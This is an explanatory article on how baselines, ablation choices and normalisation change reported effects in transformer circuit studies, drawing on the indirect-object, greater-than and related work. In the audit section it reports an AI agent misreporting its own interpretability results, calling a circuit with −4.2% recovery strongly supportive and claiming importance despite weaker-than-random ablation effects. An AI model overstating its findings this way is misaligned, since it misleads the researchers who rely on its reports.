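# Baselines in interpretability evaluations: how full-model, chance and random comparisons change reported effects

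## What is a component's effect, and what can it be compared with?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Most findings in the field include a number for how much some part of the network matters to a behaviour. That number always comes from a comparison, which may be between the network's scores with the part intact and with it disabled, or between the part and others drawn at random. The choice of baseline can make the same part look indispensable or unremarkable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, criticises many papers for claiming a gain in understanding without checking it against baselines such as random activations, single neurons or plain behavioural tests.

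### Activations, heads and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. The numbers it computes for a given input are called activations, as distinct from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Finally, the model converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

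Because the outputs are added together, it makes sense to ask what one head contributes. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. A "component" is whichever part of the model is being tested: a head, a neuron, a connection between two parts (an edge), or a feature or direction in activation space.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. The first head has stored, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". The second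 head locates this information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

### From a prompt to a number

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The task was still used as a test case in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons: the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be checked against existing literature.

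The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since a model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, the total cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit difference)

A logit difference of 0 therefore means that the two names are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about twenty times as likely as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this score to other metrics. It ignores components that raise both names equally, which help the model predict that a name comes next but not which name. It also detects partial contributions that accuracy would miss because they do not change the top answer. Its weakness is that, as a difference, it rises by the same amount whether the right answer's logit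 goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If a model strongly favours "John", almost any damage that flattens its predictions will look like progress towards "Mary", so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Ablation is the crudest way to test a head. The researcher runs the prompt, replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and measures the new logit difference. The effect is the logit difference before ablation minus the logit difference after, averaged over many prompts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) equates this quantity with an indirect effect in causal statistics, which is the change in an outcome when an intermediate variable takes a value other than its natural one.

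The uninformative value may be zero, the component's mean over some set of inputs, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues objected to zero because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing that output would do damage unrelated to the task. They instead used means over sentences with the same grammar as the originals but with three unrelated names. These means keep the grammatical information but remove the clue given by the repeated name.

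Even a careful ablation removes all the information in the head's output. If the head also helps the model detect that the text is English or that a name should come next, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to Mary. Activation patching is more specific because it changes one fact and holds the others fixed. It requires three runs of the model and a counterfactual input, which is a minimally changed prompt that calls for the other answer. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

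1. In the clean run, the model receives the original prompt and the researcher stores the output of every head. The logit difference is +3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher still subtracts John's logit from Mary's, and gets −3.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but one head's output is the stored one from the clean run. The logit difference is −1.5.

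The patch moved the score by +1.5 towards the clean answer. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which heads carry information that distinguishes the two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) builds its counterfactual inputs for this task in the same way, replacing the second occurrence of the subject with the other name.

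Patching can only reveal the effects of what differs between the two prompts. In the example above, the right answer changes both in value (from "Mary" to "John") and in position (from the first name in the sentence to the second), so a head that tracks either will show an effect. If the counterfactual prompt had begun "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave", the right answer would still be "John", but it would be the first name, as "Mary" was, and heads that track only position would show no effect. The effect of 1.5 therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head. Similarly, a published average depends on the population of tests it covers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the distribution of interventions as part of what a patching study measures.

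The direction of copying also affects the result. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component, and is a form of ablation in which the replacement value comes from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that the two tests can disagree. If a later component C fires only when A and B both do, restoring A alone has no effect, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C fires when either does, restoring A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A has no effect because B still activates C. A score near zero may therefore mean that the component plays no part in the behaviour, or only that its effect would show up when copying in the other direction.

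### Three ways to report an effect

The first form is the raw difference, which is 1.5 in the example. It keeps the units of the measurement and requires no further decisions, but it is hard to judge alone. A shift of 1.5 is large if the model's logit difference starts at 2 and small if it starts at 15.

Papers therefore often turn the difference into a percentage, with the full model's score as the 100% mark. Barez and colleagues define two such shares. Necessity is the part of the score that disappears when the component goes, and sufficiency the part that survives when everything else goes:

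necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated) / (full-model score)

sufficiency = (score with all else ablated) / (full-model score)

Sufficiency applied to a whole circuit is one way to express faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Both definitions set 0% at a score of zero. Zhang and Nanda set it at the corrupted run's score and divide the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. With the invented figures, the head's change of 1.5 is 25% of the gap of 6 but 50% of the clean score of 3. Both percentages are correct, but readers need to know the denominator to tell which one is being reported. For circuits, 0% is commonly set at the fully ablated model's score, so the percentage also depends on the choice of ablation.

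The third form measures the distance from a null distribution, which is the spread of scores that the same procedure gives when the claimed mechanism is absent by construction. A researcher can build one by drawing components from outside the claimed circuit, by randomising the network's weights, or by shuffling the labels that sort inputs into groups, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does. The effect in standard deviations is then

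z = (observed score − mean of the null scores) / (standard deviation of the null scores)

If heads from outside the circuit shift the logit difference by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the head with 1.5 stands 7 standard deviations out. If their standard deviation is 1, it stands only 1.4 out, and there is little to report. (Counting how many null scores reach the observed one gives a p-value instead.)

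Any error in a standard deviation carries over into the z-score computed from it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore requires the null scores to vary by more than the precision to which they were computed and reported. It withdraws a score of about thirty standard deviations from an earlier draft because the division had only magnified rounding error. Some z-scores in this literature also use a standard deviation that does not come from a null. Zhang and Nanda flag a head when its effect lies 2 standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. This is a sensible way to avoid judging plots by eye, but it compares the heads with one another. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still be flagged.

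### Components that need an instrument to find

Researchers can ablate heads and neurons directly because these are existing parts of the network. But to ablate a direction in activation space, they must first find it, and as Mueller and colleagues point out, this takes an additional module or procedure, which brings its own assumptions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence has a positive or negative tone. Probes are scored by accuracy. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it. Mueller and colleagues also complain that probing studies lack consistent baselines.

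A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has its own direction and pattern of activity. To ablate a latent, a researcher encodes the activations, sets that latent to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the model on it. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares each edited run with a run on the unedited reconstruction, so that the autoencoder's errors aren't counted as part of the latent's effect.

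A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to or removes from a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average activation on prompts without some trait from the average on prompts with it. The direction's effect is the resulting change in the model's output, such as a change in how often it refuses requests.

### The comparisons

All of these effects can be set against the same six baselines.

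| Comparison | How to obtain it | Question | For the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Run the intact network | Is the behaviour reproduced? | Does the circuit alone keep the logit difference? |
| Fully ablated model | Ablate every component under study | Is there anything to explain? | How much of the logit difference is left with no head working normally? |
| Chance level | Guess, or always give the commonest label | Is it better than guessing? | Does "Mary" beat "John" in more than half of the sentences? |
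| Random component | Test random components matched in size or norm | Is this component special? | Would as many other heads do equally well? |
| Randomised model | Apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights | Did training create it? | Does the method report a circuit in a network that cannot do the task? |
| Simple method | Apply a cheaper technique to the same problem | Is the elaborate method needed? | Would picking the heads that attend most to "Mary" find the same ones? |

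A good result against one of these baselines does not imply a good result against another. For example, the model might depend on a particular head to produce any fluent English. Ablating that head would greatly reduce the logit difference, so the head would seem highly necessary relative to the full model and would beat most random heads, yet it would have no particular connection with indirect objects. Similarly, a circuit that keeps 90% of the full model's score is much less convincing as an explanation if the fully ablated model keeps 85%, because the circuit adds only five percentage points.

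When a model chooses between two names, chance is one half, or a logit difference of zero. For other scores, the chance level has to be worked out. For example, a method that marks the important stretches of an input may be scored by their overlap with the stretches an expert would mark. Some overlap arises by luck, and more when the expert's stretches are long. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), on attribution methods in genomics, therefore recommends reporting the chance level and a chance-adjusted value beside every overlap score. The paper was prompted by an audit that gave no random baseline for its own overlap scores, even though its guidelines required one, so such omissions aren't always due to ignorance.

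Random components and randomised models are easy to confuse because both comparisons use randomness. Comparing a component with random ones leaves the trained network unchanged. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison, with components of matched size, for tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The randomised-model comparison applies the same method to a randomised network. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, treat it as a sanity check: results should get worse with random weights or scrambled labels, and if they don't, they probably reflect the method rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test against randomised computation and calls passing it a low bar.

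The simple method is a different sort of baseline, because a finding can still be true when the simple method matches or beats the one that produced it. A sparse autoencoder may isolate a direction that governs some behaviour, and a difference of two averages may find one that works as well with much less computation. The case for using the autoencoder would then have to rest on something other than how well its direction works.

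## Why do many papers compare only with the full model?

Papers usually summarize a circuit's performance as a percentage of the full model's score. For example, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the Mary and John task. When they ablated the other heads, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance. There are good reasons to use the intact network as the 100% mark, but the resulting percentage is less conclusive than it seems.

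### The case for the intact network

Circuit research tries to explain a particular network, so a good circuit should reproduce that network's mistakes. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. If the prompt instead gives 1732 as the year the war ended and asks when it started, the answer should be below 32, but the model still favours numbers above it. The circuit alone reproduces more than 90% of this error. That would lower its score for accuracy but raise its score against the full model, as it should, because the circuit shows where the mistake comes from.

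The same reasoning protects components that lower the score. Wang and colleagues found heads that push down the logit of whichever name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in "Mary". They speculate that this hedging limits the cost of confident errors. A search for the subset with the highest logit difference would throw these heads away, although the model really uses them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into exactly this problem. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the whole network and works backwards from the output, trying the removal of one connection at a time. It scores what remains by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

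D(full model ‖ circuit) = Σ P_full(token) × log [P_full(token) / P_circuit(token)]

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and the algorithm averages it over prompts. If removing a connection raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves it out. The divergence is zero only when the circuit gives every token the same probability as the full model does, so being more confident than the model is not rewarded. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference instead, ACDC failed to recover the negative heads. Even with the divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

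Random baselines also take more computation than a full-model comparison. A patching experiment already includes a run of the intact model, so getting its score takes almost no extra work. Each random circuit has to be run over the data separately, and a null distribution requires many such circuits. Computation was already a constraint for Hanna and colleagues, who used 490 examples rather than their usual 10,000 when they patched components one by one.

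Researchers also don't have to defend the choice of the full model as a baseline. A random circuit might match the reported one in its number of heads, its number of edges, the layers it occupies, or whether it connects the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that such choices matter, because a baseline made of disconnected circuits would be very easy to beat. They tested other circuits of about the same size and location as their own. Those that shared no attention head, or no MLP, with the original performed very badly because they interrupted the route from the input to the output. When at least one route survived, performance rose with each component shared with the original.

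A comparison with the full model can also count against a plausible explanation. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the activations that feed the important MLPs, the start years lay in order around the plot, which looked like the structure a network would need to compare numbers. But ablating the plotted dimensions changed performance little. Erasing the year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output lowered the model's score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. These comparisons were enough, without a random baseline, for them to conclude that the structure might not fully explain the model's ability to compare numbers.

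### What a high percentage leaves open

Even when a circuit comes close to the full model, other subsets of the model may come just as close. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller, naive circuit that left out the negative heads and all the backup heads. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the proposed circuit's was 0.46 away. The naive circuit would be the better explanation if this gap were the only criterion.

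They preferred the larger one because of what happens when parts of the model fail. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, since the backup heads took over their job. An account without the backups leaves out this part of the model. Wang and colleagues turned the point into a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model and compares what is left:

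incompleteness(K) = |F(circuit without K) − F(full model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. When K is empty, the gap is the ordinary 0.46. A complete circuit should keep the gap small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The proposed circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, and the naive circuit did much worse. Wang and colleagues then built K one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible. For the proposed circuit, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. The tests with random sets and whole classes therefore favor the proposed circuit over the naive one, but the 87% figure and the step-by-step search do not.

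The percentage also has to be read alongside the circuit's size, because the entire network, treated as a circuit, scores 100% and explains nothing. A score near the full model's is impressive only if the circuit is small, which is why Conmy and colleagues plot divergence against the number of edges kept. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

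A high percentage also doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, because another part of the network could do the same job. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested sufficiency and necessity separately. Their score is the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total probability of the remaining years, so it runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%. To test sufficiency, they gave the circuit the original sentence and the rest of the model a version whose start year ended in 01. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (dividing the two figures gives 89.0%). To test necessity, they swapped the inputs, and the score fell to −36.6%. It went below zero because the circuit now favoured any year after 01, including many that were too early for the original sentence.

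That reversal is better evidence than the 89.5% that the model depends on the circuit. But the circuit includes the last four of the model's 12 MLPs, and feeding the altered sentence to four other MLPs might also do considerable damage. Without that comparison, we can conclude from the −36.6% that the circuit matters, but not that it matters unusually much.

### What the founding papers compared

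All three of these papers therefore went beyond the full model, and the comparisons they added differ considerably.

| Work | Match with the full model | Is the part needed? | Other subsets | Further references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 87% of the logit difference | Every head changes the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference, once suitable other heads are gone | A naive circuit, closer to the full model but less complete | The average head's tendency to copy names |
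| Hanna and colleagues | 89.5% of the probability difference | Altering only the circuit's input gives −36.6% | Circuits of similar size and location, described without figures | Activations of irrelevant heads |
| Conmy and colleagues | Divergence from the full model at each circuit size | Each kept edge passed a removal test during the search | Circuits found by two rival algorithms | Circuits from earlier work; networks with reset weights |

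Some of these checks are stronger than others. The 1% in Wang and colleagues' row comes from a minimality test, meant to show that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, they searched for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Because they could choose a favourable set each time, 1% is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated head would score after the same search. Their copying comparison is easier to interpret. If a name mover attended fully to a name, that name would be among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

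They also used the circuit to predict a failure. Because the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of such prompts. The rate was only 0.4% in control prompts of the same form, where the extra sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's. The control was needed because a longer prompt might have caused errors regardless of its content.

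Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's results with five earlier circuits, counting how many of the known edges it recovered and how many others it wrongly included. Two of the circuits came from tiny transformers built to carry out a known algorithm. The other three were found by hand in trained language models, and Conmy and colleagues warn that these probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones. A good match with these three may therefore partly reflect earlier mistakes.

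Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests a hypothesis by whether the model's behaviour is preserved, but the hypothesis has to specify what each part of the network does, not just which parts matter. The method treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. If a hypothesis implies that an activation carries only one piece of information, then replacing it with the activation from another input that shares that information should leave the behaviour intact. Researchers make all the replacements the hypothesis allows and check whether the model still behaves as before. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

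So the founding papers are poor examples of comparing only with the full model. But the main texts of the three circuit papers don't report the spread of scores from many random circuits of the same size, which would let a reader judge how unusual a score of 87% or 89.5% is.

### What audits have counted

It is harder to tell whether later work is as careful. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the code and completes a pass-or-fail checklist. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten were repositories written by human researchers, and an AI agent produced the other 20, half as replications of earlier studies and half in answer to open questions. The reviewer, which runs on the coding assistant Claude Code, assessed each project three times and failed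 an item if any run failed it. Three of the authors independently filled in the same checklist, one person per project, and agreed with the automated verdicts more than 80% of the time.

The item with the 80% failure rate requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the key results. Majority voting across the three runs gave the same rate. Most of the failures came from the AI agent's projects, all 20 of which failed, compared with four of the ten human repositories. The item also covers only uncertainty, not the choice of baseline, so a project could pass by putting error bars on a percentage of the full model's score without testing a random component.

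Another, more relevant item is whether effects are clearly large relative to "baseline behavior or variability", and only two of the 30 projects failed it. Since the intact model's behaviour can serve as that baseline, we can't infer much from the low failure rate about how often researchers use random baselines.

Two of the agent-made projects show which errors each comparison can reveal. In a replication of Wang and colleagues' study, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, yet the agent wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The full-model baseline was enough to show that the evidence did not support this claim. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of random ablation, which a percentage of the full model's score could not have revealed. The agent had this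 result and still claimed that the circuit was important.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited whether papers state the assumptions needed for a score to be evidence of a cause. For activation patching, these include that the circuit covers every pathway behind the behaviour and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. One person coded ten hand-picked papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this required, and three more did so partially. The other two distinguished such measures from causal evidence, and both were critiques of existing methods.

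Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two coders. The coders found no dedicated section in these papers either, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu take this low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would produce the same result.

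Some of Lin and Liu's codes are also debatable. They record no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have counted against its claim, but the completeness test looks like one. Wang and colleagues used it to search for cases where the circuit and the model behave differently, found some, and reported that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

Neither audit counts how many papers use random baselines, and Lin and Liu explicitly decline to estimate how common the problems are in the wider literature. The claim that many papers compare only with the full model therefore rests on small audits of related problems and on expert judgement, including criticism of missing baselines by Barez and colleagues. The claim may well be right, but the evidence doesn't yet support a percentage.

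Both audits include a proposed standard. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to list their assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Bai and colleagues want reviewers to receive the plan, code and data along with the paper so they can rerun the experiments. Barez and colleagues make such proposals part of a wider call for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims.

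Authors could satisfy either standard without reporting a random baseline. A comparison with random circuits could test an assumption, but Lin and Liu let authors choose the test. They also anticipate that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish substantive sections from perfunctory ones. A compulsory random baseline could also become a formality, because authors could meet the requirement with disconnected circuits that almost any candidate would beat.

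## How does the choice of ablation change the percentage recovered?

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which puts the 0% mark at a logit difference of zero. But a model with every head ablated may still lean towards one of the names. Circuit studies therefore often use a normalised score:

recovered = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

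"Circuit" is the score when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. "Full model" is the score with nothing ablated, and "fully ablated model" is the score with every component under study ablated, including those in the circuit. The denominator is therefore the whole range to be explained, and the numerator is the part of that range the circuit covers.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. These numbers are invented, as are the three possible scores for the fully ablated model.

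| Fully ablated model | How this could happen | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ablation removes all preference between the names | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75% |
| −4 | The replacement activations come from a counterfactual input and reverse the answer | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 87.5% |
| 2 | Parts of the model that the study leaves alone still favour the right name | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 50% |

The circuit falls short of the full model by 1 in every row. The percentage changes because it expresses that shortfall as a share of a different range:

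1 − recovered = (full model − circuit) / (full model − fully ablated model)

The shortfall is a quarter of the range in the first row, an eighth in the second and half in the third. An ablation that damages the whole model more therefore gives the same circuit a higher percentage recovered.

In practice, the circuit's score would not stay at 3, because the researcher measures it by ablating the rest of the model. A different ablation therefore changes two of the three terms, and the percentage recovered can rise or fall.

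### What each ablation leaves in place

Ablation can replace a component's value with zero (zero ablation), a mean (mean ablation) or the component's value on another input (resample ablation). A fourth option is to add random noise to the model's input and use the resulting activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zeros and noise can both push a model far outside its normal operation.

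They prefer means and resampling because these remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. The fact that a name comes next is constant across the Mary and John prompts, so mean ablation over sentences of the same form preserves it, and the circuit only has to compute which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to compute that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

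In a toy model from *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, the same circuit fails completely under zero ablation and scores 100% under resampling. Node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. The circuit being tested consists of A and the +1 node. Zero-ablating the −1 node leaves the sum off by one, so the circuit fails. Resampling that node changes nothing, because it outputs −1 on every input.

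Miller and colleagues found the same effect in one of the tests that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC. The model is a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so the model needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but their search algorithms used or approximated resampling. The algorithms therefore scored lower for leaving out connections that were unnecessary under resampling. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and made all three algorithms work on connections. All three then recovered the correct circuit perfectly, as they did for a second tiny transformer.

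Resampling can also push the model towards a wrong answer, because the replacement activations carry information about the other input's answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, which is chance. When they resampled the whole model from prompts about players of other sports, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations pointed to a wrong sport every time. The circuit's own accuracy also dropped to 0% under resampling, so its normalised score would be 0%. In the invented example, lowering the 0% mark raised the circuit's score, but here the circuit's accuracy fell as well. Miller and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, since the original study was trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, and ablating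 the circuit destroyed performance under both methods.

Mean ablation also differs from averaging the results of many resamplings. A reader explained why in the discussion below *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the post that accompanies the paper. Let x be the circuit's activations, y the replacement activations and f the model's output. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the output for the average replacement, whereas repeated resampling estimates E[f(x, y)], the average output over all replacements. The two can differ because a neural network isn't linear. The reader also objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified until the researcher names the inputs used for the mean. A mean over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does. The authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

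### Scores above 100% and below 0

The normalised score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, because the circuit's score doesn't have to lie between those of the fully ablated model and the full model. It exceeds 100% when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's confidence, such as the negative heads in the Mary and John task. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 5 and the fully ablated model 0, the normalised score is 125%. If the aim is to reproduce the model, 125% is as far off as 75%.

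The score drops below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. That can happen if the circuit includes a component that pushes towards the wrong answer but leaves out the components that normally outweigh it. The score also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. On a prompt where the full model's outputs for the two names are almost equal, a modest difference in the circuit's output produces a very large percentage. Miller and colleagues got results above 10,000% on some individual prompts.

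This instability makes the order of averaging important. Suppose the full model scores 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2 (again, invented figures). Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores first. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to take the percentages first, and found that this gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. But averaging the scores first is much less sensitive to prompts on which the model has almost no preference, which is a good reason to keep that method and report the spread across prompts separately.

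### How far published scores move

Zhang and Nanda compared several ways of corrupting activations. Miller and colleagues later studied more variations, though among replacement values they concentrated on means and resampling. They list six choices a researcher must make: the size of the units (whole heads or single neurons, for example), whether to ablate nodes or the edges between them, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of copying, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

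Node ablation tests a larger circuit than the one claimed. When a researcher ablates the heads outside a circuit, the heads inside it can still affect one another through any connection between them, including connections that the proposed circuit omits. Edge ablation cuts those connections too. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but obtained the 87% by ablating nodes, with mean ablation that distinguished token positions.

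The table below shows how the scores changed for this circuit and for another that completes argument names in Python documentation. The second circuit originally got the name right in 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

| Choice | Mary and John circuit | Python documentation circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or resample | Resampling scores lower; the difference is statistically significant for nodes but not for edges | Mean scores much higher than resampling when ablating edges |
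| Nodes or edges | Edges score much higher, close to 150% | Edges score lower under resampling |
| Token positions | Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowers the score | Respecting them lowers the score sharply |

The 150% comes from a plot of one percentage per prompt, while the 87% is a ratio of averages, so the two are not strictly comparable. Within that plot, ablating edges still gave percentages well above those from ablating nodes. This result is awkward for the original circuit because ablating edges at the specified token positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

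The last two rows differ in opposite directions for the two circuits, so no general correction would convert one method's score into another's. Less obvious choices also changed the score. The Mary and John circuit scored higher on prompts that introduce the two names in one order than in the other, and higher when Miller and colleagues computed the ablation mean over more prompts. They needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suggest that a mean over a few prompts retains traces of particular names and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

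Scores varied widely between prompts even when the method stayed the same. The Mary and John circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it undershoots. A circuit that carried out the model's computation should match the model more closely on individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

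These scores don't include the fully ablated model's score, so all the variation comes from the circuit's own score. If the scores had been normalised, the 0% mark would have varied too. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit defined by edges with edge ablation, and a circuit defined at certain token positions at those positions. They don't recommend one replacement value for every purpose, because the right one depends on which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

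### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A percentage that changes with the ablation could still be useful for choosing between circuits, as long as the better circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, starting from reference circuits for 14 tasks. Earlier researchers had found four of these circuits in trained language models, including those for the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers with known mechanisms.

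Each rival candidate was a reference circuit with some components swapped for the same number from outside it, so the size stayed the same. The swaps replaced one component, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions at each level. The Mary and John circuit, represented with 963 edges, yielded 180 candidates.

Each circuit then received two scores. The faithfulness score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, under mean, zero or resample ablation. The behavioural score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often the predicted year was late enough. The behavioural test always used resample ablation. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better behavioural score has the worse faithfulness score.

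Each reference–candidate pair consists of a reference circuit and an edited version of it. The table gives the share of these pairs that faithfulness misranked in the language-model tasks.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Greater-than | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Python documentation | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronyms | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

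Zero ablation looks more reliable than mean ablation in the first row but less reliable in the second. The mistakes also differ in size. In the Mary and John pairs that mean ablation misranked, the preferred circuit's agreement with the full model was on average 6.6 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. In the greater-than pairs that zero ablation misranked, the average difference was 26 points.

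Resampling looks safest in this table, but its rates are low partly because the behavioural test also uses resampling. Geng and colleagues stress that errors occur even with this advantage. When they compared edited candidates with one another, resampling misranked some pairs in all 14 tasks.

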